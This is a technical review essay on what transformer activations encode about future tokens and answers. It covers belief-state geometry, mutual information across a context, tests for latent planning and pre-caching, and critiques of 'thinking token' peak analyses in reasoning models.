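Three controls tested whether a regression on 64 numbers could produce any shape. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it does not come from the architecture alone. A regression fitted to 20% of the prefixes worked about as well on the other 80%. When the group shuffled the belief states among the prefixes, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle.

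Shai and colleagues trained a second model to test whether a model keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. Mess3 cannot test this because each of its belief states gives a different next-token distribution. The second model was trained on a process that repeatedly generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Many of this process's 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the fitted points closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) and matched distances between next-token distributions much less well (R² = 0.31), so the model kept information about later tokens.

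No single layer of the second model gave a good fit. The regression recovered the 36 belief states only when it used the activations of all layers at a position. The last layer can drop distinctions that no longer affect the next token. An analysis of one layer may therefore miss part of what a position carries.

### How attention builds a belief state

Bayes' rule works through the tokens in order, while attention handles all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 gets from one to the other. They found that attention adds up a separate correction for each token:

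belief at t ≈ π + Σ(s ≤ t) (1 − 3m)^(t − s) · c(x(s))

Here π is the belief state before any token, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), c(x(s)) is the shift that token x(s) would cause on its own, and m is the probability that the source moves to each of the other two hidden states. Each step multiplies this shift by 1 − 3m, because the source may have left the state that the token was evidence for. With m = 0.15, the shift is 0.55 of its original size after one position, 0.30 after two and 0.17 after three.

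The trained model's attention weights followed this decay and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The vectors that the head copied from earlier positions pointed towards the corners of the triangle, one corner for each token.

Adding corrections only approximates Bayes' rule. Suppose m = 0.15 and the source produces the matching token 60% of the time. After two A tokens, the sum gives the first hidden state a probability of 0.75, close to the correct 0.73. After five, it gives 0.90, while the correct value is 0.81, because under Bayes' rule repeated evidence adds less and less. In the trained model, the activations after attention formed the fractal that the sum predicts, and the MLP then transformed it into the fractal of true belief states.

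The theory also predicted that one attention head is not enough when m is greater than ⅓. The source is then more likely to move to each of the other two states than to stay, and 1 − 3m is negative, so a token counts as evidence for its hidden state at even distances and against it at odd ones. A single head can't alternate like this because attention weights can't be negative. As predicted, models with one head represented the belief states incompletely and made worse predictions. A second head fixed this because the two heads pushed in opposite directions.

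Piotrowski and colleagues could thus explain how much each earlier position contributes to a later one in this small model, and why. The formula fits best when the tokens are only moderately reliable evidence, with a matching probability between 0.2 and 0.6. It also relies on attention weights that depend only on distance, whereas attention heads in language models often weight positions by content.

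### Several hidden variables at once

Real text depends on many hidden variables, such as its topic, its author's attitude and the grammar of the current sentence. A full belief state assigns a probability to every combination of their values. For N variables with three values each, that takes 3^N − 1 numbers, or about 3.5 billion for 20 variables. Tracking each variable separately takes 2N numbers, or 40.

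Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of these a transformer learns. They ran five small processes in parallel and merged their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, so nothing in the data marked the separate parts. The full belief state varies in 242 dimensions, while separate belief states for the five processes vary in 10 altogether. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations, whereas full belief states would have needed 135.

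The model also kept the five parts in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and the separation was already visible in the token embeddings. Models with 480-dimensional activations, which had ample room for the full version, gave similar results.

Tracking the variables separately loses no information if they stay independent once the observer has seen the tokens. To break this condition, Shai and colleagues replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. The observer can't tell which tokens are random, so beliefs about the five parts become correlated, and separate tracking gives worse predictions. The models still settled on about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to ten with light noise but later expanded into more dimensions with heavy noise. The researchers conclude that transformers have a built-in preference for separate tracking. Recurrent networks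 showed this preference less consistently, especially large ones.

This result makes belief states in language models more plausible by removing the objection that they could never fit. But it adds no evidence about later tokens, because in all five processes the belief state corresponds one-to-one with the probabilities for the next output. A model that encoded only those probabilities would also have passed.

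### What a linear fit leaves open

A belief state is a function of the prefix, so a lossless layer contains it even before training. The regression shows that training makes it linearly readable. Perfect prediction does not require this. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked weights that perfectly predicts the two-random-bits process although its belief states are not linearly readable.

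A good fit also does not prove that the network uses the directions the regression found. The 2024 experiments read activations without changing them, and the group notes that it did not test whether the network performs Bayesian updates. The 2025 study partly addresses this for Mess3 by matching the attention weights and copied vectors to a specific calculation.

The main obstacle for natural text is that nobody knows the true belief states, so activations cannot be regressed onto them. The 2024 sources had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A full belief state for text would have far more dimensions than an activation, so a model could at best keep a compressed version, and the theory does not yet specify which parts it would drop. One possibility is that the model might track features such as the topic and a speaker's mood separately. A probe that reads one of these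 from a language model would be consistent with separate tracking, but also with many other accounts.

### How much history natural text requires

Even without knowing the belief states of text, one can ask how large its predictive information is. If we cut a golden mean sequence in half, the halves share 0.252 bits whether it has ten symbols or a million. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, found that the halves of a natural text share more as the text gets longer, following a power law:

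I(first half; second half) ∝ L^β

where L is the length in tokens and β lies between 0 and 1. If the pattern continues indefinitely, the predictive information of text is infinite.

This measure differs from the more common one, the mutual information between two single tokens, which falls as the tokens get farther apart. Chen and colleagues constructed two families of artificial sequences that the two-token measure can't distinguish, because it falls at the same rate in both. The information between halves grows as a power of sequence length in one family and only as its logarithm in the other.

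The group estimated the information between the two halves of a text by using a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, as a stand-in for the true distribution of text. One estimator applies McAllester and Stratos's difference of losses, subtracting the model's loss on the second half given the first from its loss on the second half alone. The model assigns high probability to sentence openings at the start of a text, but a second half often starts mid-sentence, so the group used counts of token pairs to correct the loss on the second half's first two tokens. The other estimator compares the model's predictions for the second half after the correct first half with its predictions after a first half from a different text.

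Both estimators gave clear power laws over thousands of tokens, on books published before 1919 and on Wikipedia. When the group cut texts into unequal parts, the fitted exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83, depending on the dataset, the cut and the estimator. At an exponent of 0.8, doubling the length multiplies the shared information by 1.74.

Earlier estimates of the exponent varied more. Wolfgang Hilberg, who proposed a stricter form of the law in 1990, found about 0.5 for passages of up to 100 characters, and a later study using compression programs found about 0.95. The new values are probably too low, because a language model misses some long-range dependencies, which lowers the estimate most for long texts. Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model, did give lower values at long lengths.

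### The L²M condition

The power law has a consequence for a model's memory. Let z be the history state, the smallest set of stored numbers that, together with the current token, determines all of a model's later predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that in text from the model itself,

I(first half; second half) ≤ K · dim(z) + log M

where dim(z) is the number of values in z at the midpoint, K is a constant and M is the size of the vocabulary. The proof for stored numbers of limited precision takes three steps:

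1. The first half can affect the second only through z and the current token, so by the data-processing inequality the halves share no more information than z and that token together have about the second half.
2. That information cannot exceed the joint entropy of z and the token.
3. The entropy of z is at most K bits per number (16 if each number has 16 bits), and the entropy of a token is at most log M.

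To generate text with as much long-range dependence as natural text, a model therefore needs a history state that grows at least as fast as L^β. This is the L²M (long-context language modelling) condition.

In a transformer, the history state is the KV cache, the stored keys and values of all earlier positions. Each new token adds the same amount to the cache, so it grows in proportion to L and therefore at least as fast as L^β. Recurrent networks and state space models such as Mamba compress the whole past into a state of fixed size. L^β eventually exceeds any fixed size, so these models meet the condition only if they get bigger as texts get longer. In a presentation of the work, Chen and colleagues say that neither design is optimal, since a transformer's cache grows faster than the condition requires.

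Experiments with texts of 4,096 tokens are consistent with this. On old books, a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million predicted about equally well near the start, but GPT-2 did better at later positions. A GPT-2 with 355 million parameters initially predicted less well than a Mamba with 790 million, but matched it later in the text. On artificial sequences with a known distribution, the smaller Mamba models' error increased with length, while GPT-2's stayed steady.

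The bound probably does not explain these gaps. The fitted curves for unequal cuts give roughly 2,000 bits of shared information for 4,096 tokens. Even a state of 1,024 16-bit numbers could hold about eight times as much, so it would run out of capacity only on much longer texts, unless the model can use just a small part of each number. The smaller Mamba models may have had trouble learning what to store or how to retrieve it.

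The condition is also necessary but not sufficient. A large enough history state could be full of irrelevant detail, and a model could match the amount of shared information while getting its content wrong. The evidence for the power law comes from English text over a limited range of lengths, so applying it to millions of tokens is an extrapolation.

In a transformer, the condition applies to the cache as a whole and sets no minimum for any single position. Later positions can attend to many earlier ones, so one activation may carry only a small share of the information needed to predict the coming text.

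## Measuring what earlier activations say about later ones

Predictive information limits how much information an activation can share with the text still to come. How much a model's earlier activations share with its later ones is a separate quantity that has to be measured. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues estimate it for transformers they trained on an artificial grammar, a path-finding puzzle and web text, to study how far ahead a model's processing of a prompt reaches and whether it covers answers the model doesn't give.

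### From blocks of activations to codes

The method compares two blocks of activations. In the main experiments, one block contains the activations at every position in the prompt, from all layers except the last. The other is the last-layer activation at a single position. The researchers call this a decision state, because it determines the probabilities for the next token. The method has four steps:

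1. Train a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE) for each type of block. An encoder network turns the block into a short vector, the nearest of K entries in a learned codebook replaces that vector, and a decoder network tries to rebuild the block from the entry alone.
2. Run the encoders on many texts, so that each text yields a pair of codes, such as entry 17 for the prompt and entry 42 for the decision state.
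3. Count how often each pair occurs and compute the mutual information from the frequencies.
4. Divide by the largest estimate in the same experiment, which gives a normalised value between 0 and 1.

The training loss mainly penalises reconstruction error. Extra terms push the codebook entries apart and encourage the encoder to use all of them. For the grammar and the puzzle, the prompt has 256 possible codes and the decision state has 64, so the two share at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. With codebooks this small, counting is reliable. A million texts would give an upward bias of only about 0.01 bits. (The paper prints this bias with the wrong sign, so its correction would double the error, but at that sample size the difference is negligible.)

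In the shorter version of the puzzle, the code compresses a prompt block of 591,360 numbers, on average, into at most 8 bits. The reconstruction error was 75% as large as the block, compared with 47% for the grammar.

### What the normalised values can show

Normalisation sets the highest point of every curve to 1, whatever its size in bits. Suppose the shared information falls from 4 bits to 0.4 on one task and from 0.10 bits to 0.05 on another. The normalised values fall to 0.1 and 0.5, so the second task seems to preserve more information. But the first task still has eight times as much at the later position.

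Changing the codebook can also change the shape of the curve. Suppose a prompt has a prominent feature that affects the next token and a faint one that affects the tenth. A codebook with two entries may capture only the prominent feature, in which case the curve drops to zero by the tenth token. A codebook with four entries could capture both, and the curve might stay flat. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore limit their claims to trends within one setting.

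They tested the pipeline on data whose mutual information was known. They drew a label A from 1,024 equally likely values, and a label B that matched A with a chosen probability. Each value of A stood for the activations of a random ten-token text, and each value of B for a single last-layer activation. In two harder versions, each label stood for 16 texts, which were near-copies of each other in one version and unrelated in the other. In all three versions, the normalised estimate rose with the true mutual information, and larger codebooks brought it closer to the true curve.

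Getting the order right is weaker evidence than it seems. B is sometimes a copy of A and otherwise an independent random label. For any two fixed codes, however poor, the mutual information is a convex function of the copying rate and is zero when there are no copies, so it can never fall as copies become more frequent. The main experiments compare the prompt with different later positions, which may depend on different features of the prompt. The test does not cover the case where a codebook keeps some of these features and loses others.

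### The case against probes

The same group argues that probes are a poor way to measure shared information. Let X take one of ten equally likely non-zero values. Let Y₁ always be 0, and let Y₂ equal X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe given X predicts Y₁ perfectly and often gets Y₂ wrong, even though X shares no information with Y₁ and 1.66 bits with Y₂.

This is a good argument against comparing raw prediction errors, but it does not apply to V-information, which correctly gives zero for Y₁. The group also objects that V-information with linear prediction and squared error depends on the scale of the target. But a probe that predicts tokens avoids this problem because tokens have no scale. VQ-VAE codes are also sensitive to the scale of the activations.

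In the grammar task, probes were uninformative in practice. A small network given the prompt's activations predicted the next token clearly better than chance, but not the tokens after it. Another network, trained to predict later last-layer activations, made similar errors however far ahead it predicted.

### How far ahead the shared information reaches

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used the 12-layer GPT-3 Small architecture for the grammar and the puzzle. They trained some models on next-token prediction and others on multi-token prediction, in which extra output heads also predict tokens further ahead.

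The grammar produces sentences of 16 to 67 tokens, and each prompt was the first 8 to 24 tokens of a sentence. The prompt's code shared the most information with the first decision state. Ten tokens later, the normalised value had fallen to about a fifth. Multi-token training slowed the decline only slightly, and a larger model with over 300 million parameters showed the same rapid fall.

In the path-finding puzzle, the prompt lists the connections of a network in random order, and the model must write a path from node 1 to node 2. The other nodes get random labels from 3 to 28. Correct paths have four nodes in the short version and six in the long one, including the start and end nodes. In the short version, the prompt's code shared more information with the decision state for the second intermediate node than with the one for the first. In the long version, the normalised values stayed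 fairly high for all four intermediate nodes.

The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, but the puzzle's design offers a simpler explanation. Exactly two connections in each short puzzle include the goal, node 2, and each names the last intermediate node of a correct path. A model can find these nodes with a single lookup. The start has at least four neighbours, some of which lead to dead ends, so finding a correct first step requires combining several connections. The prompt's code may therefore contain more information about the second intermediate node just because that node is easier to identify. A backward search would also begin by looking up the goal's neighbours, so the measurement is compatible with both explanations.

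### Information about unused paths

Every puzzle has two correct paths and at least one decoy, which starts at node 1 but ends somewhere other than node 2. The paths share no intermediate nodes. For puzzles the model solved, the researchers divided the information the prompt's code shared with the unused correct path by the information the code shared with a decoy.

| Puzzle | Training | Ratio, unused path to decoy | Accuracy |
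|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next-token | 7.60 ± 0.78 | 92% |
| Short | Multi-token | 6.29 ± 0.17 | 88% |
| Long | Next-token | 1.45 ± 0.01 | 60% |
| Long | Multi-token | 1.82 ± 0.27 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the models take alternative answers into account. But a code that recorded only the goal's neighbours could again explain the result, because the unused correct path includes one of them and the decoy includes none. Running the pipeline on an untrained network would help show how much of the ratio comes from the prompt alone.

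The drop from about 7 to below 2 doesn't show that models consider fewer alternatives on longer paths, because the calculation and the puzzles also changed. For short paths, a separate VQ-VAE gave each whole path one of 512 codes. For long paths, the researchers computed the mutual information with each node separately and averaged the results. The short puzzles had two decoys, while the long ones had one.

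The more accurate model had the higher ratio in both versions. The researchers suggest that better solvers keep more information about alternatives, but two comparisons are little evidence for this, and the difference in accuracy on short paths is within the variation between training runs.

### Recent positions and late layers in web text

For web text, the group trained an eight-layer model and divided each layer's activations over the last 192 positions of the prompt into blocks of 16 positions. They assigned each block one of 1,024 codes. The most recent blocks and the last layers shared the most information with the upcoming decision state, though earlier blocks and lower layers still shared some.

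Part of this pattern follows from how the blocks are defined. The first decision state is the last-layer activation at the end of the prompt, so the most recent block in the last layer contains it. But the pattern also held for the next decision state, which lies outside all the blocks.

The group then examined the most recent block in more detail, to find out how much its first 15 positions add to the final one. They reported a normalised value of about 0.3, well below the value for the whole block, and concluded that most of the block's information comes from the final position. The calculation doesn't support this conclusion. Write E for the 15 earlier positions, F for the final one and D for the decision state. The paper uses the difference on the left below as an estimate of I(E; D | F), but by the chain rule

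I(E, F; D) − I(E; D) = I(F; D | E)

The difference therefore measures how much information the final position adds to the earlier ones. A low value would mean that the earlier positions contain most of the block's information, which is the opposite of the stated conclusion.

Even this corrected reading is uncertain. The group used the whole block's information about the following decision state in place of I(E; D), so the 0.3 is the difference between the information the block shares with one decision state and with the next. The chain rule also requires separate codes for E and F, but the pipeline gives the whole block a single code. The general preference for recent positions doesn't depend on this calculation.

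### Reading future tokens from a single activation

Earlier work had found that activations contain information about later tokens. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to read several upcoming tokens from one activation in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the activation at "in" might already contain information about "York" as well as "New".

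The best method in "Future Lens" copied an activation into a run of the same model on an unrelated prompt, made up of ten vectors trained to bring out information about later tokens. It predicted the token after next with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs. Accuracy was highest for activations from the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to predict from the last layer.

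These figures probably overstate how much the activation alone contains. In the copying experiment, the model also received the correct intervening tokens, so its input included "New" when it had to predict "York". Linear predictors given only the activation reached about 25% accuracy at the layer where the copying method worked best. The test also included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy for the token after next was 95% where the model was most confident and 26% where it was least confident.

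### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A model might contain information about later tokens for different reasons. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two:

- **Pre-caching:** the model computes a feature at one position because it will help at later positions, even if it doesn't help with the next token.
- **Breadcrumbs:** the features that best predict the next token also happen to help later.

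During training, a prediction error at position 50 normally changes the weights in two ways. It improves the processing at position 50, and it adjusts the processing at earlier positions so that attention can retrieve more useful information from them. Wu and colleagues blocked the second effect, a procedure they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read earlier activations, but it isn't trained to prepare them for later use, which is known as pre-caching. The resulting increase in prediction error, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

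The first experiment used a task in which preparing for later positions helps. Each position receives a random number x, and some positions must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. A two-layer transformer does best if it computes the sine at each position in advance, and ordinary training produced this solution. When 30% of positions required the sum, the normalised error was 0.003 with ordinary training, 1.03 with myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

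On web text, the gap was much smaller. GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues concluded that small language models rely mostly on breadcrumbs, but found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

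The gap in loss between myopic and ordinary models depends on more than model size. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on simple children's stories and found a gap of 0.76, with losses of 3.29 for the myopic models and 2.53 for the ordinary ones. Grammatical features, such as parts of speech, were about as easy to read from both, so the myopic models' higher loss must have other causes.

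Rofin and colleagues identified a third reason that activations contain information about later tokens. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if training develops a feature for position 50, the model may also compute it at position 10, even if it is useless there.

To examine a larger model, they removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B and compared each removal's effect on the next prediction with its effect on later ones. They also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. The map relied less on features with relatively large effects on later predictions. Reading future tokens from an activation therefore seems to depend more on features that help with the next prediction, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis implies.

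### From shared information to planning

All three mechanisms can create mutual information between a prompt's code and later decision states. This information can also arise without any preparation, because the prompt affects everything that follows. If a model always picks its most likely next token, the prompt determines the entire continuation, so the prompt's activations determine every later decision state whether or not the model plans.

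Predictable text has the same effect. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many future tokens, but the task requires no planning. They propose two conditions for planning: an internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word, and it must cause the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise requires that the representation influence the tokens in between, and *What's the plan?* (2026) proposes separate measures for the two conditions.

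A simple case is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that predicts "accountant" as the coming noun should continue with "an". Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 14B correctly chose "an" in over 80% of such sentences, while the two smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the predicted noun made "an" less likely, so those features affected the choice of article before it.

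They found much less planning over longer distances. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line, larger models often ended the second line with the new rhyme. But the words leading up to it did not make the new rhyme any easier to produce.

In another test, Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story by introducing an animal. In some models, probes could often identify the animal from the activation at the end of the prompt. But when they replaced that activation at every layer with one from a prompt that led to a different animal, the second animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, possibly because the models could still attend to the original story at the other positions.

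Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar gap between the information activations contain and the information the model uses. In ordinary text, their linear probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from token frequencies. In rhyming couplets, probes at the line break predicted the final word far better, though it came eight tokens later on average. In larger models, these probes also did better than probes at the first word of the second line.

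The line break may contain the rhyme only because attention copied it from the end of the first line. Ma and Rui tested this by replacing the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of completions then used the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, even though probes could decode the rhyme there too. Those two models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

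## Information about the final answer along a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. One can ask how much each token position in that reasoning reveals about the correct answer, and whether a few reveal much more than the rest.

If each problem has one correct answer and the activations are lossless, every activation from the end of the prompt onwards determines the problem and therefore its answer. Exact mutual information with the answer is then the same at all these positions, even before the model has worked anything out. Only usable information can grow as the model reasons. For example, the prompt "17 × 24" determines 408, but a simple probe will probably find 408 more easily after the model has done the multiplication.

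### Peaks at "So" and "Wait"

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, looked for informative positions in six open reasoning models, five from DeepSeek's R1 series and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. They used 100 competition problems from the MATH dataset and followed four steps:

1. Let the model solve a problem, and record the last-layer activation for each token it generates.
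2. Run the reference answer, including its worked solution, through the same model and record an activation for it.
3. Compute HSIC, the similarity-based measure of dependence, between each activation from step 1 and the one from step 2.
4. Call position t a peak if its score m(t) is unusually high for that text:

m(t) > Q3 + 1.5 · (Q3 − Q1)

Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles: a quarter of the scores fall below Q1, and three quarters fall below Q3. Peaks made up between 0.5% of positions (in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version of R1) and 4.8% (in the 8-billion-parameter Llama version). Qian and colleagues then applied the final matrix to the activations at the peaks to see which token each one predicted. Common predictions were "So", "Let", "Hmm", "Okay" and "Wait", which the group named thinking tokens. Peaks also appeared on science and medical questions, where the list included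 "She" and "He".

This rule finds outliers in almost any series, so the low percentages are not evidence of special moments in the reasoning. Independent draws from a normal distribution exceed the threshold 0.35% of the time, and draws from an exponential distribution 4.8% of the time. The percentages for all six models fall between these values. The recorded texts averaged only 490 to 512 tokens, which suggests that they were cut off at 512, many of them probably before the model reached an answer.

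The group also compared five of the reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning model had the higher average score in all five pairs, for example 4.04 against 1.77 in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen pair. Peaks also stood further above the median in the reasoning models. Their average distance from the median, measured in interquartile ranges (Q3 − Q1), rose from 3.36 to 4.52 in the smaller Llama pair but only from 2.55 to 2.60 in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen pair. HSIC depends on the scale of the activations, so reasoning training could raise the average score just by changing that scale.

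### What counts as a sample

HSIC compares two tables of similarities among n samples. One activation and one answer vector make only one sample, and with n = 1 the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the n samples must be obtained another way.

Qian and colleagues plot a separate curve for each problem. Taking one pair from each of the 100 problems would give 100 pairs at each generated token position, but only one curve for the whole collection.

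More likely, the samples are the individual numbers inside the two vectors, paired in order, so the first number in the activation goes with the first number in the answer vector. The paper does not state this, but a follow-up supports it. Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026), in *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, say they follow the original implementation, and they compare the first 512 numbers of each activation with a single answer vector, averaged over the answer's tokens.

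If so, the score measures whether two particular vectors have related patterns of high and low values, much as a correlation coefficient would. It does not estimate mutual information between the activation and the answer, which is zero when the problem, the text and the answer are all fixed, because nothing varies. Shuffling the numbers in the answer vector changes the score, because each number is then paired with a different number in the activation, but it can't change any mutual information, because the shuffle is reversible.

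Some of the average scores that Qian and colleagues report are around 4, but their printed formula can't give a value above 1 with the Gaussian similarities they describe. Their code must compute something else, perhaps a rescaled version of HSIC.

A peak may therefore mean only that an activation resembles those of solution text in general. "So", "Let", "Okay" and "Wait" often open sentences, and last-layer activations largely reflect the next token, so activations just before a new sentence could resemble the reference solution whatever the problem is. Scoring each text against the reference answer to a different problem would test this. If the peaks stayed in place, they would not reflect anything specific to the answer. Neither group reports such a test.

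One result from Yauw and colleagues suggests a general resemblance. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model began its working with "Okay" on all 200 maths problems, and the 7-billion-parameter one began with "First" on 192. This opening token was a peak in 27% to 58% of cases, depending on the model, although the model had not yet written any reasoning.

### Two error bounds

Qian and colleagues connect their peaks to accuracy through two theorems. Let y be the correct answer, |Y| the number of possible answers, p the probability that the model answers wrongly, and h(1), …, h(T) the activations along the reasoning. Write J for the sum of the conditional contributions:

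J = Σ I(y; h(j) | h(1), …, h(j−1))

The theorems then state that

p ≥ [ H(y) − J − H(p) ] / log₂(|Y| − 1)

p ≤ ½ · [ H(y) − J ]

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. More information means lower values for both bounds.

By the chain rule, J is the information that all the activations jointly contain about the answer. Each term in J measures only the information a position adds to the earlier ones, while the plotted scores compare each position with the answer separately. Suppose there are 16 equally likely answers, the first activation determines the answer, and every later activation repeats it. Each position separately shares 4 bits with the answer, but the first term in J is 4 bits and the rest are 0. A late peak in the plotted scores may therefore add nothing to J. In an appendix to the final version, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that J cannot exceed H(y),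 however long the reasoning gets.

The bounds are also of little use for real models. In a lossless model, J reaches its maximum of H(y) at the first position, because the activation determines the problem and the problem determines the answer. The upper bound then implies that the model never makes a mistake. Its proof wrongly assumes that the model always picks the most probable answer given its activations, as an ideal reader with unlimited computation would. The lower bound does hold for real models, but when J is at its maximum, it guarantees only that p is at least some negative number.

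### Banning and repeating thinking tokens

Most of the evidence that thinking tokens matter comes from experiments on the models' output. Qian and colleagues set the probability of generating some of these tokens to zero and tested the models on three sets of maths problems. Accuracy fell substantially, whereas banning the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little effect. The decline was uneven, partly because the models sometimes generated substitutes, such as "But wait" when "Wait" was banned.

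Frequency may explain much of the contrast. "So" and "Let" are common in mathematical writing, while most words in a large vocabulary never appear in a given solution, so banning those words changes nothing. The description of the experiment does not include any matching for word frequency. Banning a word also removes the text that would have followed it, so the ban can't show that the activation at that position held information about the answer.

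The group also tried to exploit the peaks. In representation recycling, a chosen middle or late layer processes the activation twice whenever the model generates a thinking token. This raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, by 20% in relative terms. A model that had solved ten of the problems would need only two more for such a gain. The group compared this method with the unmodified model. Repeating the layer at other tokens would show whether the choice of position mattered.

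A second method adds a thinking token when the model has finished, which makes it continue. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the original Llama model stopped improving beyond a budget of 1,024 tokens, while the model with added thinking tokens kept improving. On AIME24, the method did slightly worse than the original at some intermediate budgets and overtook it above 6,144 tokens. These results show that prompting a model to continue can help, which could be true even if the activations at "So" or "Wait" aren't especially informative.

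### Bandwidth decides where the peaks are

If the kernel bandwidth σ in HSIC is badly chosen, the similarities no longer distinguish between samples, a problem Yauw and colleagues call kernel collapse. Qian's group had chosen σ by searching between 50 and 400.

Yauw and colleagues tested three of the R1 models on 200 problems in each of four areas. They set σ to 50 for the two Qwen models, and for Llama they used the median distance between activations in each text. Answers that consisted only of "True" or "False" caused a collapse, so the group rewrote them as full sentences. The percentage of problems with at least one peak still varied enormously:

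| Model | Maths | Code | Logic | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 63.0 | 79.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 35.0 | 54.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 96.5 | 87.0 | 91.5 | 89.5 |

The smaller Qwen model's zero on logic depends on the bandwidth. When the group varied σ for this model, 41.5% of the logic problems had a peak at σ = 10, none at 25 or 50, and 60.5% at 200. (The published figures are not fully consistent. For code at σ = 50, this experiment gives 94.0% instead of 79.5%.)

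Bandwidth also changed which tokens the peaks fell on. At σ = 10 and 25, they were mostly punctuation and spaces. At σ = 100 and 200, words such as "So", "The" and "I" became common, especially on logic and common-sense questions. The link between peaks and thinking tokens therefore depends partly on the experimenter's choice of bandwidth.

Peaks were also unstable across repeated runs. Yauw and colleagues generated three solutions to each maths problem with different random seeds, then divided the number of peak tokens common to all three runs by the number found in any of them. Leaving out problems without peaks, this ratio averaged 0.23 for the smaller Qwen model, 0.28 for the larger one and 0.09 for Llama. In each model, the token that recurred most often was the standard opening, such as "Okay".

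### Do peaks coincide with deeper processing?

Yauw and colleagues also examined how late in the network each prediction settles. They applied the logit lens after every layer and compared the resulting distribution with the final one. A token counts as deep if the two distributions remain clearly different until the last 15% of layers.

Between 63% and 94% of peak tokens were deep, depending on the model and the type of problem. The group concludes that peaks identify the relevant part of a model's deepest processing. But deep tokens made up 46% to 76% of all tokens, so a random selection would also have contained many. The lowest overlap, 63% for Llama on code, is within that range and may be no better than chance. Sentence openings could again explain the higher overlaps, because many words can begin a sentence and the prediction may take longer to settle there.

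The same study suggests that peaks separate genuine reasoning from lucky guesses. It calls a maths problem genuine if the model solved it in all three runs and at least one peak token recurred in all of them. It calls a problem lucky if the model solved it at least once but no peak token recurred. But for each model, the two groups together contain exactly as many problems as the model solved in all three runs. Both groups therefore seem to consist of problems the model solved every time, and to differ only in whether a peak token recurred.

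Yauw and colleagues report that genuine problems have fewer peaks, based on negative effect sizes. But negative values must mean that genuine problems have more peaks, because the appendix gives an effect of −1 for a comparison with lucky problems that have none. This is expected, since a problem needs peaks to count as genuine, and a token is more likely to recur when there are many peaks. When the researchers directly compared peak stability between problems solved in all three runs and the others, they found no significant difference in any model.

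The follow-up confirms that the procedure finds outliers in new tasks and that these often include reasoning words, but it weakens the claim that the outliers mark fixed points where a model learns the answer.

### The generalization ridge

Other work avoids the sampling problem by comparing many texts. Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, took the activation at the last token of each input and the embedding of the correct next token, so each input supplies one pair. They built a table of similarities A for the activations and another, B, for the correct tokens, and estimated

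I ≈ S(A) + S(B) − S(A ∘ B)

Here S is the spectral entropy of a table and ∘ multiplies two tables entry by entry. In several models and tasks, the estimate rose through the early layers, peaked before the last few layers and then fell. The group calls this peak the generalization ridge and proposes that layers there hold features that also work on unfamiliar data, while the final layers memorise patterns from training.

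The clearest test used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. The model was trained on number sequences that increase by a fixed step and wrap around at 13, with random distractor numbers mixed in, and was asked for the tenth term. It was also tested on sequences that wrap around at other numbers. An earlier layer's answer was obtained by skipping the layers above it.

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, familiar sequences | Accuracy, unfamiliar sequences |
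|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 9 | 0.230 | 1.5% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
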